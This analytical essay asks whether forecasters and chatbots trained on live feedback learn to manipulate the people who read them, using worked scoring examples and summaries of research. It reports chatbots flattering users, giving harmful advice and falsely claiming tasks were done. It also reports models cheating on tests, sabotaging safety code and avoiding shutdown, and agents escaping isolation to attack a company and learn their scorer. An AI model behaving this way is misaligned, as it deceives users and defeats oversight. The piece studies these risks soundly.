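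A forecaster could similarly learn to misreport only on the few questions where its reports have influence. If it misreported by 12 percentage points on 2 per cent of its questions, its average error would rise by only about a quarter of a point. An auditor would have to check those questions separately to notice the misreporting.

The chatbots' written reasoning is weak evidence that such behaviour does not require a system that aims at reward. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This fits Turner's view that reward can strengthen a behaviour without becoming the system's goal, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its reply. The result also suggests that a developer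 who searched a forecaster's reasoning for plans to influence readers might find only sincere-sounding arguments for its forecast.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data, although the models then did better on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in the therapy and political settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

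### Incentives that training did not act on

In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues found that training a chatbot on conversations of up to ten turns did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. Optimal-policy analysis failed to predict this, because a chatbot with more turns can do more to influence a user, so the best policy should be at least as manipulative. The researchers attribute the result to unstable training and expect the harm to grow as long-horizon methods improve. The result suggests that chatbots trained with present methods learn quick ways of influencing people much more easily than slow ones.

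In the number-prediction test by Krueger and colleagues, gradient descent missed a delayed gain because the updates left it out. The training on longer conversations was meant to include such a gain but optimised for it poorly. Developers can rely on leaving the gain out of the updates as long as nothing else reintroduces it, whereas poor optimisation protects users only until someone improves it.

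### Training on real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained chatbots at Meta using the hearts that people can attach to a reply, which only about 0.1 per cent of replies receive. They trained a network on a million examples from real conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then used its prediction as a reward when training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users' reactions therefore affected the Llama model's training only through a network fitted to past reactions.

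Three versions of the chatbot were compared in live use, with at least a million prompts each. Giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. If the ordinary chatbot received about 1,000 hearts in a million replies, the smaller gain would be about two standard errors and the larger about six, so the larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly.

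When training pushed too hard on the heart reward, the model added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies, because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Optimal-policy analysis would predict such lines but not how far training went, because the other rewards and a penalty for departing from the original model limited the change.

Han and colleagues suggest also using the predictor, together with checks for safety and accuracy, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten earlier versions, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once each version went live. They warn that slow signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict. In Meta's data, people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot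 in their second week.

OpenAI ran an accidental test in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI thinks this probably helped to weaken its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so its behaviour can't be attributed to the ratings alone. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

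Selection among models failed to catch the problem and made it worse. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The offline test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery.

A user who gives a heart or a thumbs up may have been influenced by the reply, or may already have liked that kind of reply. The counts don't distinguish the two, so neither case shows that a chatbot changed what its users believed or wanted. Both show that rewards from live users push a model towards whatever draws approval, even at the expense of other aims. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about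 facts and code.

Developers still train models on users' live reactions. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its Composer model this way and found that at one point the model avoided penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods instead of a single positive reaction. If training starts to exploit one of these predictions, the developer can see which one and turn its reward into a penalty.

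### What the simulations assume about people

Each simulation fixes in advance how people react, so the system only has to learn that reaction. Hudson's decision maker believes the forecasts and follows a formula. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research in which people who saw a lot of opposing political content became more polarised, but they simplified it heavily. Their 75 per cent limit, meant to stop users from clicking on everything, was arbitrary.

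The language models that simulate users in the chatbot study are richer, but the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that this behaviour needs to be realistic for only a small minority, since the chatbot learned to target 2 per cent of users. This argument works well for a service with millions of users, some of whom will be vulnerable. It works less well for forecasts, because persuading one gullible reader isn't enough to cause an event such as a bank run.

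The simulations also leave out changes in trust. Users who discover that their trip was never booked will stop believing the chatbot, and readers of a forecaster that gives 20 per cent for events that happen 32 per cent of the time may eventually correct for it. In the linear example, a loss of trust would make people respond less to the forecast, which would reduce the gain from misreporting. In the threshold example, the report of 0.95 comes true whenever people act on it as expected, so its record would increase their trust.

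### Forecasters with real readers

None of these studies trained a forecaster on real events that its own published reports could change. Hudson's forecaster had a simulated reader, and the companies trained chatbots on approval rather than accuracy. The chatbot results make it plausible that live training could teach a forecaster to influence its readers where the gain is large and the feedback is quick. They give little evidence about questions that take months to resolve, or about influence as weak as that in the linear example.

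A definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests how to run the missing test. They count a recommender as exploiting its influence if it behaves differently from one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not change people. A developer could approximate this comparison by training two copies of a forecaster on live questions with an audience. The first would be scored on the reports it published. The second would be trained with decoupled approval, which scores a different sample from the published one. If the copies' reports on the same new questions later differed by more than those of repeated runs of the same training, the developer would know that the incentive had affected what the first copy learned. In the linear example, with enough training, the first copy would report 0.20 and the second 0.40.

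The forecasts need to have readers in both arms of the comparison. Suppose the developer instead compared a live forecaster with one that nobody read. A supervised forecaster that had started above 0.60 in the threshold example would report 0.95 with readers and 0.30 without them. The developer would conclude that it was exploiting its influence, although its updates never rewarded it for doing so.

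## Whether more capable forecasters converge on manipulative forecasts

Until someone tests forecasters trained on live questions with an audience, predictions about what greater capability will do to forecasters rest on indirect evidence. People who expect trouble often argue that capable predictors converge, but this can mean three different things:

- **Convergence on accuracy.** Where reports have no influence, better forecasters come closer to each event's true chance, and so agree with one another.
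- **Convergence on some fixed point.** Where reports have influence, better forecasters give reports that are true once made.
- **Convergence on the performative optimum.** Where reports have influence, better forecasters give whichever report has the best expected score, counting its effect on the event.

| Convergence on | Event with a chance of 0.40 that ignores forecasts | Linear example | Threshold example |
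|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | no prediction | no prediction |
| Some fixed point | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.95 |
| The performative optimum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Capable forecasters would be fully manipulative only if they converged on the performative optimum, because only then would they choose reports for their effect on the score. A forecaster that converged on fixed points would report 0.40 in the linear example however capable it became, but in the bank-run example it could still settle on the report that causes the run.

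### How good language-model forecasters are

The evidence for convergence on accuracy is now strong. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons in which AI systems trailed professional forecasters, including by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals were still ahead, and projected that AI systems could pass its own community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

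By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench scores forecasts of events that have not yet happened. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the observed one would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

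Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists this as a caveat and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) raises a different doubt in *The copier line*. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on market questions. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August 2026, 442 had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

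Performance on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of performance on other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody has yet shown the same for conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

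### What their training rewards

Many leading systems are general-purpose language models inside a program that gathers information and combines answers. Cassi's program generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, startups also re-run their systems on past questions, using snapshots of the data available at the time, to find which instructions and information would have worked better. The outcomes of those questions are already fixed, so this selection can't favour forecasts that influence them.

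Some developers train the language model itself on outcomes. *FutureWorld* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 110,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and a 120-billion-parameter model that Mantic trained on about 10,000 past yes-or-no questions. UniPat AI trains its Echo model on live questions but uses a rubric to reward the reasoning process instead of the outcome. The three models trained in *FutureWorld*, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated as they trained on the outcomes of live forecasts.

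Of these arrangements, only FutureWorld's could reward a forecaster for influencing the event, and only if somebody acted on the forecasts within a day. Many of its questions are about things that acting on a forecast could not change, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84 or 85°F.

The best argument against convergence on the performative optimum is therefore that almost nothing in the training of current forecasters favours a manipulative report over an honest one. This argument would no longer apply if developers used policy gradient to train forecasters on live questions, publishing one report at a time to an audience.

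### From past questions to live ones

Training on past questions penalizes manipulation. In the linear example, where a report of p gives the event a chance of 0.24 + 0.4p, a report of 0.20 lowers the expected loss by 0.008 on a live question but raises it by 0.04 on a past one. The model may be unable to tell the two kinds of question apart.

Suppose a share w of the training questions are live and react as in the linear example, the rest are past questions with a chance of 0.40, and the model can't tell them apart. Minimising the average loss over both kinds gives a best report of

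0.40 − 0.04w/(1 − 0.8w).

The best report is 0.20 if every question is live, about 0.367 if half are, and 0.3996 if one in a hundred is. Training on a large historical dataset with a few live questions would therefore produce almost no manipulation.

A more capable model is more likely to tell live questions from past ones, for instance because a live question mentions events later than anything in its training text. If it was trained only on past questions, training never rewarded or penalised its answers to live ones, so those answers depend on how it generalises. It may have learned to report what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, what will happen once people have read it, or whatever scores best.

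These habits give identical reports on past questions, but they can lead to different outcomes in Hudson's intensive care unit, where a forecast above 70 per cent triggers extra care that usually saves the patient. A forecaster that ignored its readers would be the least accurate, but its patients would do best. It would report 90 per cent, the risk of death without the extra care, so the patient would get that care and probably live. A forecaster that sought the best score would report exactly 70 per cent, so the patient would not get the extra care and would probably die. A forecaster that looked for a report that would still be true after staff had read it would find none.

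We have some evidence on how forecasting skill generalises, but not on which of these habits a model learns. After training only on yes-or-no questions, all three FutureWorld models improved on a benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases they outperformed GPT-5.4 with web search. The weaker results on conditional questions suggest that skill doesn't transfer to every kind of question. A forecaster needs to answer conditional questions well to work out its own influence.

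### Whether a network would learn to search over reports

One way manipulation could arise, according to Hudson, is that a network compares candidate reports by their expected score. On past questions, this comparison is useless because the best report is the event's probability.

Searching over possible reports can also make the forecast worse. Suppose a network estimates the event's chance separately for each report it considers, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the event has a 0.40 chance whatever the forecast, a report of 0.20 will look better than one of 0.40 about one time in ten, and choosing it adds 0.04 to the expected loss. Training on past questions would weaken this kind of search, or teach the network that its reports don't affect the outcome.

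Even on live questions, the search would succeed only if the network could predict how the event's chance changes with its report. This causal question is harder than a conditional one, because events happen more often after high forecasts even when nobody reads the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could approach causal questions by making many conditional forecasts that differ in one variable, which would be unreasonable to ask of a person but would take a machine little compute. Comparing all 101 whole-percentage reports would also take little compute. To measure skill at causal forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The same method could measure a response function if the game's players read the forecasts.

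Training does reward searching for evidence and for explanations that fit it, and this could lead to fixed points by accident. John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes how. Machine A forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is plausible. In A's model of the world, another machine, B, is nearly always right, and somebody important will ask B for a forecast and act on it. A story in which B is wrong looks implausible, so A changes B's forecast in the story to match the events. The important person would then act differently, so A changes the events, and it repeats these revisions until the forecast and the events agree.

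A can do this without knowing that it exists. In the comments, Maxwell conceded that the revisions might not always reach a fixed point, because making one part of the story more plausible can make another part less plausible. He still thought a good search would tend to find a fixed point, since stories with accurate forecasts are among the most plausible.

The search might also favour some fixed points over others. In the threshold example, the event has a 95 per cent chance of happening after a report of 0.60 or more and a 30 per cent chance otherwise, so after B reports 0.30 there is a 70 per cent chance that it doesn't happen. If A thinks B equally likely to report 0.95 or 0.30, the most probable story is the one in which B reports 0.95 and the event happens. A would then forecast the more predictable future without comparing scores. This bias would disappear if A instead weighted every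 story by its probability.

Forecasters already read each other's work. FutureWorld doesn't stop its models from searching prediction markets, where AI systems increasingly trade, or sites that aggregate odds. Maxwell's remedy is to ask for forecasts that assume nobody will act on them or on the forecasts of any other highly accurate predictor. Like the counterfactual oracle, such forecasts answer a different question from the one most users have.

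### Whether low loss fits the data better than other aims

A network could also come to aim directly at a low loss. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested that such a network might tamper with its stored answers. The reply was that trained networks adopt simpler aims. Dai answered that simpler aims wouldn't achieve as low a loss if the training data were diverse enough, so enough training should eventually produce a network that aims at the loss itself. He thought it quite plausible that training would first produce something else, such as a network that behaves well in training only to serve some other goal.

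Another commenter described how a network's goal might shift from giving accurate answers to matching a stored value. As the network learns more about its own training, it discovers that the stored value always matches the accurate answer, and it may start to treat the stored value as the goal. If some stored values are wrong, they predict the score better than the accurate answers do, and continued training would push the network further toward matching them.

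The size of this push depends on how common and how predictable the errors are. Suppose 1 per cent of past questions have the wrong official answer, and a skilled forecaster can tell which ones. On each of these questions, a forecaster that gives 95 per cent to the true answer has a loss of about 0.90, while one that gives 95 per cent to the official answer has a loss of 0.0025. Averaged over all questions, the difference is 0.009, slightly more than the gain from misreporting in the linear example, and training on past questions does reward predicting the official answer. If the forecaster can't predict the errors, the difference disappears. Even a forecaster that doesn't aim at a low loss could learn which websites make mistakes.

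Dai's argument is still the best explanation of how training that never rewards influence could produce a forecaster that seeks it. A forecaster that learned from past questions to aim for a low recorded loss would have a reason to misreport on live questions, where people read its forecasts. But the training data reward predicting official answers, and several habits other than aiming for low loss fit those data equally well.

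Demski accepted that manipulative networks might turn up in practice, perhaps because they are simpler than honest ones. He was more interested in the long run, where he thought manipulators lose if training doesn't reward manipulation. He extended his argument about Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy.

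Suppose two hypotheses in Solomonoff induction start with equal weight. On Mondays the manipulative one gives the actual outcome only nine tenths of the probability that the other gives it, but this shifts the published forecast in a way that makes Tuesdays easy to predict. Both hypotheses predict Tuesdays equally well, so the manipulative one loses a tenth of its weight relative to the other each week, and after 22 weeks it has about a tenth as much. Eventually it has too little weight to shift the published forecast, and Tuesdays become hard to predict again. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing power, so at least for influence on later questions, greater capability doesn't by itself lead a predictor to the performative optimum.

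The same weighting works against manipulation of a question's own outcome. Each hypothesis gains weight by giving a high probability to what happened, regardless of how the published forecast affected it. In the linear example, this favours hypotheses that match the event's chance after publication, and the forecast moves towards 0.40.

### Whether influence grows with skill

Better forecasters attract more readers who act on their forecasts, so a forecaster's influence may grow with its skill. Mantic's quickest buyers have been hedge funds, one of its founders told Hürriyet Daily News. Mantic also gives a large American company scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government. Another founder said it helps customers decide which medical treatments to fund. A forecast that a treatment will fail could end its funding and so come true.

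The table shows what happens as readers respond more strongly, with the fixed point held at 0.40 while the slope of the response function changes. The last column gives the size of an ordinary forecasting error that loses as much as the best misreport gains.

| Slope | Best-scoring report | True chance after it | Gain over reporting 0.40 | Equivalent forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.0001 | 1 point |
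| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.0007 | 3 points |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.0023 | 5 points |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.0080 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 20 points |

Doubling the slope from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the gain twelve times as large. Under the same scoring rule, a forecaster could therefore have almost no incentive to misreport when it advises a few traders and a considerable one when it advises most of a market.

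As a forecaster becomes more skilled, it also has less to gain from forecasting better. If its estimates are typically off by ten percentage points, better forecasting can lower its loss by about 0.01, more than misreporting can at any slope up to 0.4. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, place too much confidence in their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. So present systems probably have more to gain from forecasting better than from misreporting on most questions. That will change if they keep improving, but even a large incentive to misreport matters only if training responds to it.

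Competition weakens the incentive to manipulate. If five equally trusted services share the influence in the linear example and each tries to get its own best score, they settle at about 0.385 instead of 0.20. A single service that most people trusted would face the full incentive.

### Advisers that become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step and is therefore faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what data to look at and which experiments to run.

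Forecasting systems already choose their own data. FutureWorld's models must search the web at least once before answering, and training rewards the searches that lead to better forecasts. The models control what they read, but not the events they forecast.

A forecaster that trades on an event has a financial stake in its outcome. FutureSearch, the company behind one of the top systems in the Metaculus Cup, bets where its AI thinks the market is wrong. Its portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had grown by 6 per cent since June from $100,000, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose a trader in the linear example buys contracts at 40 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens, and then publishes a forecast. The contracts are worth most if the trader forecasts 100 per cent, which raises the event's chance to 64 per cent and adds 24 cents to each contract's expected value. The trader gains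 this profit at the expense of accuracy, because the forecast's expected Brier loss rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

Economic pressure could therefore lead to manipulation, but not necessarily to the performative optimum of the forecasting score. That optimum is 20 per cent here, but the trader publishes the opposite extreme. To predict this system's behaviour, an analyst would have to know what it had bought.

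Some critics of Branwen's argument expect the two kinds of system to specialise. They think most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict very large, fixed collections of text, and that agents add a comparatively thin layer on top. If so, the part of the system with the most knowledge of the world would come from training that never rewards influence, and developers could concentrate on auditing the layer that acts.

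### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

There is little direct evidence on whether capability increases influence. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among simulated recommenders made their audiences change more, but only when the recommenders were more than 60 per cent accurate. There is much more evidence on reward hacking, and most of it concerns programming.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent at a second set of tasks. METR thought the main reason was that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. A capable model's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on how much it knows about its scorer.

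Reward hacking can also spread to unrelated tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming an evaluation, such as poems written to satisfy a poor grading method. The models then gamed other evaluations and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that it knew to be exploitable. At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of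 the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

A forecaster built on a general-purpose model could therefore inherit a habit of gaming its scorer from training on programming tasks, even if its forecasting data never rewarded it. This strengthens the argument that forecasters might generalise badly from past questions to live ones. However, neither study tested forecasts. Programming exploits usually work at once and bring a large, certain gain, whereas a forecaster that tries to influence events may wait months for an outcome that its forecast barely affected. Turner would classify most of these cases as specification gaming, not as the pursuit of reward for its own sake.

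An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about motives. During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked, but what they wrote is an imperfect guide to why they acted, because 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

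The incident shows that highly capable agents will go well beyond what a test's designers allowed in order to learn how it scores them. A forecaster with the same tendency would try to find out which website settles its question, when the program checks it and what happens if the answer is missing. Human forecasters also study how a question will resolve, and reading the rules carefully is part of the skill. A forecaster can do all of this without changing the event. The incident would be much stronger evidence about manipulative forecasts if the agents had tried to change the facts their answers described.

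For a forecaster trained on past questions, the most rewarding exploit is to find the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI matches superforecasters on past questions, partly because later information had leaked into the systems' research. If an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, finding the answer lowers the expected loss by 0.24, thirty times the gain from the best misreport in the linear example. It also works on the first attempt, even if nobody reads the forecast. Reward hacking in such a forecaster would probably first appear as unusually good results on past questions, followed by ordinary results on live ones.
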